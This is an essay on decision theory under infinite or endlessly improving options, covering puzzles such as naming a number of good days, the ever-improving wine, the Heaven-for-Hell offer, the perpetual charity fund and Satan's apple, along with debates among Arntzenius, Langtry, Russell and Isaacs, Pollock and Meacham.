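Arntzenius and colleagues say that when there is no best option, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. If each day adds the same amount of value, they would rank the choices instead of asking which are rational. Asking for one year is more rational than asking for none, two more rational than one, and so on. No number counts as either permissible or forbidden.

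Langtry considers this kind of ranking incoherent. He holds that a theory should recommend against an action whenever a rival is more rational, and under that condition the ranking implies that you should not name any number. Arntzenius and colleagues can reject the condition. Ranking runners by speed doesn't imply that anyone should avoid being the second fastest, and when there is no top choice, ranking choices needn't imply that you should avoid every choice that ranks below another.

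One day ranks below two, and a trillion days rank below a trillion and one, but this ranking alone doesn't show that someone who names one day makes a far worse mistake than someone who names a trillion. To show that, we need a scale of value that measures how much each person gives up.

How one chooser compares with another can still matter a great deal. In *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a forum post about a similar game, a player names a number and then learns that adding another million would have relieved the suffering of a planet full of people. The post concludes that a player who had relieved that suffering would have been more effective and therefore more rational, but that no player is perfectly rational.

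It is also unclear what would make you name one number rather than another. Arntzenius and colleagues compare you to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. We expect it to go to one of them rather than starve, although it has no reason to prefer that one. The comparison explains how you could name a number at all. But the ass has no reason to regret its choice, since the other bale was no better, whereas you could always have named a better number.

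### Seven days, or sixty-six thousand

How much value you give up by naming a number depends on whether value has a ceiling. If n days are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the ceiling is 1, and anyone who will tolerate a shortfall of 0.01 may name seven or any larger number. Arntzenius and colleagues give a vague guideline for this case, which is to pick a large number.

Seven days is a small number because the scale is so steep that the first day is worth half of everything any finite life could offer. Suppose instead that every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. Then 10,000 days are worth 1/2, 20,000 are worth 3/4 and 30,000 are worth 7/8. To come within 0.01 of the ceiling, you need 66,439 days, or about 182 years. To choose a number, you therefore need to know the ceiling, how quickly value approaches it and how much value you are willing to give up.

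Another advantage of the rule "name any number within 0.01 of the least upper bound" is that it satisfies the removal premise. Removing options can lower the least upper bound but never raise it, so an option that was close enough stays close enough. On the first scale, for example, the rule permits seven days when all the numbers are on offer. If only seven and eight are left, the least upper bound drops to the value of eight days, 255/256. Seven days fall short of that by 1/256, or about 0.004, so seven is still permissible.

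The near-optimal rule violates the pair premise, because it lets you choose seven days over eight, but you never lose more than 0.01 in value by doing so. You can lose much more under a fixed rule such as "30,000 days or more is good enough", which would let you choose 30,000 over a billion. The fixed rule also permits nothing if the only numbers on offer are ten and twenty, whereas the near-optimal rule permits either, since their values differ by less than 0.01 on both scales.

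The tolerance of 0.01 is still your own choice, but you can give reasons for it. If you have 66,439 days on the slower scale, no longer life would be worth even a one per cent risk of getting nothing. Your days are already worth at least 0.99, while any longer life is worth less than 1, so a 99 per cent chance of it is worth less than 0.99. The tolerance therefore reflects how much risk you would take for more life, and you can check it against your attitude to other risks.

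Neither a bounded nor an unbounded scale has a best number. One more good day is always better, so the two premises rule out every number on both scales. On a bounded scale, though, you can name a number high enough that no larger one would be much better.

If n days are worth n, their value has no upper limit, so any number you name falls short of some other by more than any amount you choose. On that valuation, if you have 30,000 days, you should give them up for a one per cent chance of anything more than three million. The fountain of youth could offer years with or without an upper limit. If standing d metres away gave you 100/d years, you would get 100 years at one metre and 10,000 at one centimetre, with no limit as you moved closer. If it gave you 100 − d years (for distances below 100 metres), standing one centimetre away would leave you less than four days short of the 100-year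 limit, which you could approach but never reach.

### Where could the cut-off come from?

Suppose someone insists on a cut-off even though value has no ceiling, and says that 30,000 is the smallest good enough number. Nothing in the list singles it out. Above 30,000, the options go on improving by one day at a time without end, but the same is true above 29,999 and above three million. The number 30,000 beats 29,999 smaller numbers, but every number beats some quantity of smaller numbers, and nothing in the list makes one quantity matter more than another.

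Looking at proportions doesn't seem to tell you where to stop, because whatever number of days you name, you could have named twice as many and added 100 per cent. You might stop when one more day would add only a tiny fraction, since it adds 0.01 per cent to 10,000 days and much less to a million, but you aren't limited to adding one day at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that with no ceiling, one can give a guideline only relative to an arbitrarily stipulated threshold.

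Langtry describes the minimum as fuzzy. This deals with one complaint, that it would be odd if 29,999 days were too few and 30,000 were enough. There may be no sharp line between too few days and enough, just as no single grain of sand turns a collection into a heap, even though heaps exist.

However, the fact that a boundary is vague doesn't show roughly where the blurred region lies. "Tall" is vague too, but we know the borderline for an adult is somewhere under two metres because we know how tall people usually are. The endless list has no usual number, so a blurred region around 30,000 is no easier to justify than one around 30 billion.

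Langtry looks beyond the list of options to the chooser's own values. If you died tomorrow, some of your important aims would be unfulfilled. For example, you might believe that people should do all they can to overcome estrangement from family and old friends, but not have done so yet. Some range of lifespans will be long enough that your life as a whole would not be disappointing by your own deepest standards, though a longer life would still be better. Langtry says that you have surely satisficed wisely if you name a number about a thousand times larger than those near the bottom of that range. If the bottom of your range is 20,000 days, you would name 20 million, which is almost 55,000 years.

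This gives a better reason for a cut-off than anything in the list, but only the bottom of the range comes from your values. Multiplying by a thousand takes you well clear of the blurred region, but so would multiplying by a hundred or a million. The method also requires you to value something other than the number of good days. Langtry, discussing which world to create, concedes that if value is just the sum of momentary pleasures, there seems to be no principled way to say which worlds are good enough. The same applies if n good days are worth n.

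A standard that depends on the person raises another problem. We Are Optimizers objects that if being reasonable means only meeting whatever standard you happen to hold, then any choice can be rational. The paper's example is someone who is going blind from overwork but is satisfied only with maximal wealth. Similarly, someone naming a number of good days might think three are plenty. Langtry says people should adopt and cultivate their standards rather than rely on whatever dispositions they happen to have, but someone might reflect carefully and still be content with very little.

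Langtry also considers the opposite worry, that for any standard there is a higher one that it would be more rational to hold. He doubts that higher standards are always more rational. He adds that even if there is an endless series of better standards, a coherent theory can't advise against holding each one while also advising you to hold one of them. This repeats his original argument, so it depends on the same assumption that reason must leave you something permissible.

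### Must a rational person's scale have a ceiling?

If every rational person's utility scale had an upper limit, everyone could at least name a near-optimal number of days. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that rationality requires such a limit, because they find nothing incoherent in Methuselah's preference for small chances of extra life.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue against preferences of this kind. They start with Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and ranks gambles by their average payoff. She owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on, just as our earlier coin-tossing lottery gave days. The average payoff is infinite, so Lin prefers the ticket to any finite sum, even though the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum.

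A stranger offers Lin $100 plus a ticket for the same gamble with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket. The trip to make the swap costs $50, so she would gain $50 overall, and she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home with it, having wasted $50. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, because she values her own above any finite sum. Lin could have foreseen this, and she would have been better off staying at home.

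Russell and Isaacs blame Lin's preferences, which violate an extension of the *Sure Thing Principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's version, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good under each of finitely many possibilities, exactly one of which will occur. Russell and Isaacs extend this to infinitely many possibilities, each with some positive probability. Given any result for the stranger's ticket, Lin prefers her own, and given any result for her own, she prefers the stranger's. Under the extended principle, she must therefore prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

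Lin makes a mistake that you can't make when naming your days. She ends up with an option worse than staying at home, and no option dominates staying at home. When you name a number, every option is dominated, and Russell and Isaacs agree that choosing a dominated option is then not especially blameworthy. So their argument, which concerns the scale someone uses to value the offer, doesn't show that naming a number is irrational.

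They require *limitedness* instead of a ceiling. One life is at least twice as good as another, relative to having no days, if a fair coin toss between the first life and no days is at least as good as the second life for certain. Limitedness forbids any endless sequence in which each item is at least twice as good as the one before. A scale on which n days are worth n violates this, because the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on doubles forever.

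Limitedness implies that there is a number of days such that no larger number is at least twice as good. Otherwise, you could start with any number, move to one at least twice as good, and repeat this without end, which limitedness rules out. So there is a finite lifespan that you should not stake on a fair coin toss, however many days you could win. On the scale that halves the remaining distance every 10,000 days, 10,000 days is already such a lifespan. Limitedness is weaker than bounded utility, since it lets someone value a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park.

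Arntzenius and colleagues reply to such cases that anyone who makes several decisions over time and can't commit herself in advance may suffer a foreseeable loss without being irrational at any point. Lin's decisions to set out and to go home were each reasonable when she made them. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply has nothing to do with infinity. If it is sound, it also undermines the same argument for Savage's original principle, which most decision theorists accept. Their answer is strong for anyone who accepts Savage's principle because violating it leads to foreseeable waste, but it won't trouble someone who thinks that only single decisions can be irrational.

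But Russell and Isaacs admit that their conclusion is hard to accept. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who argues that if utility has a ceiling, you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness, if they start far enough in the future, for a chocolate bar today. If the bar is worth a millionth of the ceiling on the scale that halves every 10,000 days, then once you have 199,316 days, or about 546 years, all the further days you could name are together worth less than the bar. Russell and Isaacs note that McGee assumes the bar adds the same value however long and happy your future is. Methuselah's preferences don't depend on this assumption, and Russell and Isaacs say they "seem fine".

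Those preferences cause their own problem. If he values each extra day equally and has named 30,000, he would give up all those days for a St Petersburg ticket that pays in days, although fifteen times out of sixteen it would give him sixteen days or fewer. He would do the same if he had named 30 billion. Russell and Isaacs leave open whether this makes him irrational. If it does, he should change how he values extra days, and he can then name a number that no larger one is twice as good as. If it doesn't, no number he names will be close to the best he could have had.

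## Waiting for a wine that always improves

When you name a number of good days, you name it once and God grants it. Choosing repeatedly over time adds another way to go wrong. Suppose that each day you can take what you have or wait for something better, and waiting always looks like the better choice. If you wait every time, you end up with nothing.

The philosopher John Pollock gave a well-known example in a 1983 paper, *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but he imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Suppose its owner will never die, has only this bottle and doesn't mind waiting. Every day he reasons that the wine will be better tomorrow and leaves it in the cellar, so he never drinks it.

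The plans "drink on day 1", "drink on day 2" and so on form an endless improving sequence, just like the numbers of good days. The later the date, the longer the plan matches never drinking at all, so the plans approach never drinking. Suppose the wine on day n is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The values of the plans then approach 1, but never drinking is worth 0. A sequence of ever better choices has a *discontinuity at infinity* when its limit is worth much less than the value the choices approach. The owner of the wine can therefore get nothing by making one sensible-looking choice after another, whereas someone naming a number of days gets nothing only if she refuses to name one.

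### Waiting is better only if you stop later

Waiting beats drinking today only if the owner drinks on some later day. It is surprisingly hard for him to count on that.

Suppose that every day he does whatever is best given what he will do later, and that he foresees his later choices correctly. Tomorrow he could drink better wine than today's, and he will wait again tomorrow only if waiting is worth even more. So waiting today is worth more than drinking today. The same holds every day, so he never drinks. But then waiting gets him nothing and he would have done better to drink, which contradicts the supposition that he does whatever is best. Nobody who owns this bottle can always do what is best in this sense and always foresee his own choices.

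An owner who waits forever because he wants better wine is therefore wrong every day about what he will do. Each morning he expects to drink the wine later. If he knew he never would, he would open it at once.

### Two days in Heaven for one in Hell

Waiting does the owner of the wine no harm, but it harms Donald Trump in "Trumped", a puzzle in the paper by Arntzenius and colleagues. God visits Trump in Purgatory and offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts again and keeps accepting every evening, so he spends every day in Hell.

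Let's say a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If Trump stops after ten days in Hell, he gets twenty days in Heaven, and his total is 10. If he stops after a thousand, his total is 1,000. If he never stops, he spends eternity in Hell. The owner who never drinks his wine is no worse off than someone who never had a bottle, but Trump would have done far better if God had left him in Purgatory.

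Arntzenius and colleagues say that Trump's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. A day in Hell earns him two days in Heaven only if he eventually goes there. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will make another offer after he declines one. If God renews the offer whenever Trump returns to Purgatory, he can repeatedly spend a day in Hell and then two in Heaven, and has no reason to put Heaven off. If declining ends the offers, every further day in Hell adds 1 to his total, and no stopping point is best.

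St Peter's offer of a day in heaven for each mark made in hell fills that gap, because the newcomer knows all the terms from the start. The terms are also much more generous than Trump's. If each mark takes a second, a day in hell earns 86,400 days in heaven, which is more than 236 years. This makes it harder for the newcomer to stop, because he would give up a whole day in heaven to avoid one more second in hell.

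### The devil's offer

Edward Gracely's devil's offer (1988), which Arntzenius and colleagues mention as a relative of "Trumped", adds chance. A woman in hell may play one game against the devil, on a day of her choosing. She goes to heaven forever if she wins and stays in hell forever if she loses. Her chance of winning is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, and n/(n + 1) on day n.

Suppose first that winning is worth 10,000 to her, that losing is worth nothing, and that each day of waiting costs her 1. If she waits from day n to day n + 1, her chance of winning rises by

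(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

On day 98, waiting another day would raise her chance of winning by 1/9,900. That is worth about 1.01, slightly more than the 1 she loses by waiting, so she waits. On day 99 the rise would be 1/10,100, worth about 0.99, so she plays. Her chance of winning is then 99 per cent, which is worth 9,900. Subtracting 98 for the days she waited leaves 9,802. Playing a day earlier or later would be worth about 0.01 less.

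A larger prize makes her wait longer, but not forever.

| Value of winning | Best day to play | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 999,999 | 99.9999% |

Each time the prize becomes a hundred times larger, she waits about ten times as long. For a prize of a trillion, she should play after about 2,700 years.

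Eternity in heaven can have a finite value if she cares slightly less about distant days. Suppose that a day in heaven is worth 1 and a day in hell 0, and that for each day she has to wait for something, she multiplies its value by 0.9999, her *discount factor*. Eternity in heaven, starting now, is then worth 1 + 0.9999 + 0.9999² and so on, which adds up to 10,000. Waiting to play postpones heaven, which lowers its value to her. On these assumptions the best days to play are 99 and 100, which are equally good.

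If the prize is infinitely valuable, she should never play, because every increase in her chance of heaven is worth more than a day in hell. On day 999,999, waiting another day adds only about one in a trillion to her chance, and she still waits. This argument has to assume that any increase, however small, is worth another day in hell. We can't derive that by multiplying the prize by her chance of winning it, because half of an infinite value and two-thirds of an infinite value are both infinite, so every day would come out equally good.

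Her chance of winning rises every day in both versions, so a chance that always improves isn't enough to cause endless delay. The delay is endless when the gain from one more day always exceeds the loss. This is true for the woman in hell when no finite loss matters next to the prize, and for Trump because he always gains two days for each one he gives up. The gain from keeping the wine may shrink towards nothing, as it does on the scale 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, but the owner loses nothing by waiting. If he had to pay even a small fixed rent for his cellar, he would eventually do better to drink the wine, for the same reason that a one-cent charge stopped the endless swapping earlier.

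### The charity that never spends

In 1995 Cliff Landesman set the puzzle in a charitable trust, and Arntzenius and colleagues cite his paper for a realistic version. A trustee holds a million dollars to feed the hungry, in a fund that earns 5 per cent a year. If the price of a meal stays the same, she can feed 5 per cent more people by waiting a year. After a century the fund has grown to about 131 million dollars, and her reason to wait is as strong as it was at the beginning.

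This version doesn't need anyone to live forever. When a trustee retires or dies, her successor takes over the fund and has the same reason to wait. The owner of the wine disappoints only himself by waiting, but the trustees let one generation go hungry so that they can do more for a later one, and then do the same to that generation.

Donors who want their money to do as much good as possible face a similar choice between giving now and investing to give later. The answer depends on how much good the money can do, not just on how fast the fund grows. If the cost of helping someone rises by 4 per cent a year, perhaps because other donors have already paid for the cheapest ways to help, a fund that grows by 5 per cent can do only about 1 per cent more good each year. The benefits of a gift made now can also grow. A child who recovers from an illness may earn more as an adult and support her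 own children. If the benefits grow by 5 per cent a year as well, investing the money first gains nothing.

Donors also learn over time which kinds of help work, and this favours waiting. But they can't expect to learn the same amount every year, and research into what works may need money now. So learning alone is a reason to wait for a while, but not forever.

### How a risk of loss changes the answer

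A donor who waits may also lose the money. A government might seize it, the managers might steal it, or later trustees might spend it on something the donor would have hated. Suppose the fund grows by 5 per cent a year but has a 3 per cent risk each year of losing everything. Each dollar in the fund today then has an expected value next year of 0.97 × 1.05 = 1.0185 dollars. This is more than a dollar, so a trustee who goes by the expected amount should wait. With a 5 per cent risk, the expected amount is 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 dollars, and she should spend the money now. The two choices are equally good at a risk of about 4.76 per cent.

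If the risk stays at 3 per cent, she has the same reason to wait every year. The table gives the result for a fund that starts with one dollar.

| Years of waiting | Chance that the money survives | Amount if it survives | Expected amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% | $1.63 | $1.20 |
| 100 | 4.8% | $131.50 | $6.25 |
| 500 | 1 in 4.1 million | $39 billion | about $9,600 |

The expected amount rises without end, although the money is less and less likely to help anyone. After 500 years, almost all of the expected amount comes from a one-in-four-million chance of an enormous fortune. If the trustees wait forever, they are certain to lose everything eventually. A constant risk can therefore make waiting forever even worse, while the case for waiting one more year still holds.

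The same kind of risk does give the owner a best time to stop waiting when the gains don't grow in proportion to what he already has. Suppose the wine is worth n after n years, and each year the owner has a 2 per cent chance of dropping the bottle. If he waits another year after year n, the expected value is 0.98 × (n + 1), which is more than n when n is less than 49. He should drink in year 49 or year 50, which are equally good. Each year adds the same amount to a larger value, so the percentage gain falls until it no longer makes up for the risk. The fund, by contrast, gains 5 per cent however large it gets.

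The trustee also has a date to stop waiting if the risk increases. If the risk is 3 per cent in the first year and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it reaches 4.7 per cent in the eighteenth year and 4.8 per cent in the nineteenth. She should therefore spend the money after eighteen years.

A donor may also think that large sums do less good per dollar than small ones. Suppose a fund has to be four times as large to do twice as much good. Growth of 5 per cent then adds only about 2.5 per cent to the good it can do. That isn't enough to make up for a 3 per cent risk, so she should spend the money now. If the money faced no risk, the good it could do would still increase every year, and the original puzzle would return.

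### Picking a date and keeping to it

The obvious advice to the owner of the wine is to pick a date and keep to it, as Quinn advised the self-torturer to do with a setting on his dial. But the owner then faces the same difficulty as the self-torturer. If he picks day 1,000, the wine will still be better on day 1,001, so why shouldn't he wait one more day?

Arntzenius and colleagues think that a revisable plan gives no reason to stop. In their example, a woman may take any finite number of pieces from an apple divided into infinitely many. She may announce that she will stop after the first million, but once she has them she still has a compelling reason to take another. They also reject the reply that her series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is rational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about a whole series couldn't motivate anyone.

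The objection is weaker against the owner of the wine. Eating another piece of apple is better for the woman whatever she does with the rest, but waiting another day is better for him only if he drinks the wine later. On day 1,000 he has to predict what he will do if he breaks his resolution to drink. If he breaks it because tomorrow's wine is better, he will have the same reason to break the next resolution.

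Suppose the wine's value has a ceiling of 1 and reaches 0.99 by day 1,000. As with the 66,439 good days, no further improvement is then worth a 1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing. If he breaks his resolution for a reason that will still apply tomorrow, he can hardly be 99 per cent sure of keeping the next one, so he has a real reason to drink on the day he chose.

The reason is weaker if the wine's value has no ceiling. Suppose the wine is worth n on day n. If he has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a new plan to drink on day 2,000, that plan is worth 1,980, nearly twice as much as drinking on day 1,000. The old date would look better only if he thought it more likely than not that he would never drink the wine if he switched.

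The reason is also odd because it is weakest for people with good self-control. If he were sure he would drink on day 1,001, he should wait until then. An impulsive owner doesn't have to solve this problem, because if he has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of opening the bottle on a whim, he is practically certain to drink it eventually, after about a thousand days on average.

Pollock himself came to think that looking for the best plan was a mistake. *Against Optimality*, his paper on how robots and other agents should plan, gives the example of an office robot that can deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is slightly better than delivering to office 2. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering to office 1, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Pollock argues that since one can almost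 always improve a plan by adding something useful, we can't expect there to be a best one. He thinks an agent should adopt a good plan, act on it when the time comes, and replace it if a better one turns up.

Pollock distinguishes his rule from Simon's satisficing, in which an agent who has found a good enough plan stays content with it even after finding a better one. A satisficer who decided that day 1,000 was good enough could drink the wine then without regretting day 1,001. Under Pollock's rule, it is rational to change one's overall plan if and only if the change raises the plan's expected value. Postponing the drinking from day 1,000 to day 1,001 raises it, and so does postponing again the next day.

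Pollock's rule suits an agent that needs time to find better plans and sometimes has to act before it has found them. In *Publications*, Pollock (2013) writes that his later book on decision-making grew out of the question of what he should do given all his actual cognitive limitations. A robot exploring a planet, for example, has to take shelter when a sandstorm approaches, even if more thought would have produced a better route. The owner of the wine, however, already knows of a better plan whichever date he picks, and nothing ever forces him to act.

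Something other than the wine can give him a reason to stop waiting. Suppose an old friend visits on day 1,000, and drinking the wine with her would be worth an extra 0.01. If the wine is already worth 0.99 and can never be worth more than 1, waiting can't make up for missing her visit. So it makes sense for him to pick a date when he has some other reason to drink, late enough that he has little left to gain from the wine itself. If the wine's value rose by 1 every day, her visit wouldn't be enough reason to stop.

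He can also *bind* himself, which means fixing his future choices so that he can't reconsider them. For example, he can give the bottle to a friend who will open it on day 1,000 whatever he says. A donor can do something similar by writing a closing date into the trust's founding document. She still has to choose the date, and if the fund grows safely by 5 per cent a year, every date is worse than a later one. But if she writes 2080, the trustees in charge then will have to spend the money.

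## Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, she is not punished. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden for greed. Either way, she eats every slice she takes. Arntzenius and colleagues present this as a harder case related to "Trumped". Trump went wrong by ignoring his later choices, but Eve can think about all of hers and still be expelled.

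Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes in the story. Satan cuts the apple in half, then halves what is left, and so on, so slice n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple and is worth 1/2ⁿ to Eve. Expulsion is worth −10 to her.

| Slices Eve takes | Apple eaten | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The first two | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| The first seven | 127/128 | about 0.992 |
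| Every second slice (2, 4, 6, ...) | 1/3 | about −9.67 |
| All except slice 1 | 1/2 | −9.5 |
| All | 1 | −9 |

The first n slices are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is also one of the scales used for good days. Every finite plan is worth at least 0, and no infinite plan is worth more than −9, so any finite plan beats any infinite one by at least 9. But no finite plan is best, because Eve can always add a slice she left out. The best infinite plan is to take every slice, so if she were sure to lose the Garden anyway, she should eat the whole apple.

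Satan asks Eve to consider one slice at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking slice 1 gives her half an apple more and she stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave whether or not she takes slice 1, and taking it still gives her half an apple more. Taking slice 1 therefore dominates refusing it. The same is true of each of the other slices, so she takes them all.

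The self-torturer's steps must have added some pain that he didn't notice, since the top of the dial hurt and the bottom didn't. Eating one more slice of the apple adds no danger, because one slice never turns a finite number of slices into an infinite one.

### Choosing every slice at once

Suppose Eve has to hand Satan a complete list of the slices she wants. By his reasoning, she should list them all, which is absurd, since a blank list would be better by 9. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that each slice is worth having whatever else is on the list, but they deny that she must therefore choose a list that includes it.

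The inference is tempting because it works when there are finitely many options. Their example is dressing for a party. Your green trousers look better than your other trousers whatever shoes, socks and shirt you wear with them. You own finitely many clothes, so at least one outfit is best. A best outfit must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by changing into them. So you should wear the green trousers.

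This proof works only if a best outfit exists. Applied to Eve, it shows only that a best list, if there were one, would include every slice. The full list is therefore the only candidate, but it is worse than the blank one, so there is no best list.

Another way to find the fault is to start with a blank list and add one slice at a time. Each addition makes the list better. If there were only a thousand slices, and each were worth adding whatever else was on the list, the full list would have to be better than the blank one. Satan couldn't set his trap with a thousand slices, because if Eve had to leave for taking all of them, adding the last one would lose her 10 and no longer be worthwhile. With infinitely many slices, no single addition completes the list, so even a long run of improvements doesn't show that the full list is better than the blank one.

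Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not choose dominant options in infinite cases. They would have Eve list some very large finite number of slices. On Meacham's scale, listing just the first seven brings her within 0.01 of the least upper bound.

### Choosing one slice after another

Now suppose Satan offers the slices one at a time. In Meacham's timetable, he offers slice 1 after a minute, slice 2 thirty seconds later, slice 3 fifteen seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every slice within two minutes. What Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself and whether she thinks each choice will influence later ones.

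If she can bind herself before the first offer, she is back to choosing a list, such as the first million slices and no others. But if she can bind herself at any slice, she can always take the present one and put off binding herself until the next, and so never do it. Meacham notes that even when she can bind herself, choices that lead to disaster remain permissible, although she no longer has to make them.

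If Eve cannot bind herself, she should consider how each choice influences the others. If she is confident that taking slice 1 would make her take all the rest, and that refusing it would make her refuse all the rest, she should refuse, since 0 is better than −9. For later slices, a much weaker influence is enough reason to refuse. Slice 10 and all the slices after it are together worth 1/512, or a little under 0.002. If taking slice 10 raises her chance of expulsion by one in 5,000, that lowers her expected value by 0.002, so she should refuse it however it affects her other choices. For slice 20, a rise of one in five million is enough.

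Satan's reasoning held Eve's later choices fixed, so it also assumes that she can't influence them. Arntzenius and colleagues grant that if Eve is always sure her present choice won't affect her later ones, she is rationally required to take every slice, and so to lose the Garden. They admit that this can seem unwelcome. But she makes no mistake at any slice, and they don't count her inability to bind herself as a failure of rationality.

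To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors who sit in separate cubicles and care only about her interests. Advisor 37 decides about slice 37, advisor 38 about slice 38, and so on. Suppose all the others have already decided. Advisor 37 can then get Eve about seven trillionths of an apple by saying yes, and he can't save her by saying no. So he should say yes, and so should every other advisor. An outsider might think the committee was badly organised, even though no advisor could have done better.

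The comparison is convincing about the advisors. It applies to Eve only if her successive choices are as separate as the choices of different people, and most people don't think of their own choices that way. Someone who refuses slice 101 because she decided to stop at 100 usually expects this to make the next refusal easier. If Eve believes this even slightly, she isn't in the advisors' position.

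In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think Fred is irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" and didn't. Eve can form an intention too, but the next slice always gives her a reason to break it, which Fred never has.

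Arntzenius and colleagues assess Eve's choices one at a time, never as a series. Bacon (2011) describes puzzles in which an agent can respond rationally to any single choice in an infinite sequence but not to all of them, even when the choices are independent. Eve's problem is different, since she can make every choice as Arntzenius and colleagues recommend. But Bacon's puzzles suggest that judging choices one at a time may leave out something about rational agents.

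### Tiny chances of a slip

The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that whatever stops Eve must be extremely reliable. Suppose that after refusing slice 1, she still has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later slice. Since there are infinitely many slices, she is certain to take infinitely many of them and lose the Garden.

However many times she has slipped, the chance that she never slips again is zero, because the chance of refusing the next N slices is 0.9999999 to the power N, which approaches zero as N grows. Even slips that become rarer can ruin her. If the chance of a slip at slice n is 1/n and slips are independent, she still takes infinitely many slices, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound. She is safe if the chances have a finite total. If the chance at slice n is 1/2ⁿ, for example, she makes one slip on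 average over the whole series, so the chance of infinitely many slips is zero.

So a small chance of refusing for good helps Eve more than the certainty of almost always refusing. If refusing slice 10 has a one-in-5,000 chance of making her refuse every later slice, and otherwise changes nothing, she has enough reason to refuse it. If refusing it would instead give her a constant 99.99999 per cent chance of refusing each later slice, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well eat the slice.

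### Can the theory blame her inability to bind herself?

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's loss on her situation, not on the theory that advises her. Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle, and they confirmed to him that they accept it. The principle says that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. By "binding" he means having extra options, each of which takes the agent straight to the outcome of some plan. Willpower is not a substitute, because an Eve who followed the theory at every slice would never have reason to use it.

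Meacham objects that the principle would settle other disputes, such as the one over Newcomb's problem, in ways its defenders shouldn't welcome. In that problem, a very reliable predictor shows you two boxes, and you may take only the first or both. The second always holds $1,000. The first holds a million dollars if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. *Causal decision theory*, which judges acts by what they cause, tells you to take both, since your choice can't change what is already inside. *Evidential decision theory*, which judges acts by the outcomes they would be evidence for, tells you to take only the first. Critics object to the causal theory because people who follow it usually leave with $1,000, while people who follow the evidential theory usually leave with a million.

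Causal theorists can reply that evidential theorists do badly in other cases, including one that Arntzenius himself devised. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If an evidential theorist hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

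The Binding Principle defeats this reply. An evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke, so the principle implies that her losses don't count against her theory. Binding doesn't help the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before he was born. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne are causal decision theorists, and the principle that protects their theory from Satan's apple also removes one of its best answers to Newcomb's problem.

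The principle also excuses conduct that looks foolish. Meacham describes a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who believes that Death is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would enter. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so under causal decision theory he should turn back. He wanders thirsty for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach a city before jackals come for him at nightfall. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would go straight to one city. According to the principle, the four hours don't count against the theory.

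Meacham himself objects that whether Eve would do well with extra options has no bearing on how a theory advises her when she lacks them. He accepts the weaker rule that a theory isn't at fault for a result no theory could avoid, but other theories can avoid Eve's expulsion. He constructs a *cohesive decision theory*, which has an agent evaluate complete strategies from her initial point of view and then act on the best, as if she had bound herself to it. If a workable rule lets Eve stay in the Garden, we can't blame her expulsion entirely on Satan's set-up.

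But cohesive decision theory doesn't keep her safe. Eve has no best strategy, so Meacham lets an agent in her position choose any strategy that comes extremely close to the least upper bound. If she may choose any strategy that falls short by no more than 0.01, she may follow "take the first seven" and stop. But at slice 8 she could switch to "take the first eight", which is also permissible, and at slice 9 to "take the first nine". If she keeps switching, each slice she takes belongs to some permissible strategy, yet she takes them all. Meacham claims only that the theory permits her to stop, so she isn't required to ruin herself. To be safe, she has to pick one of the permissible strategies and keep to it.

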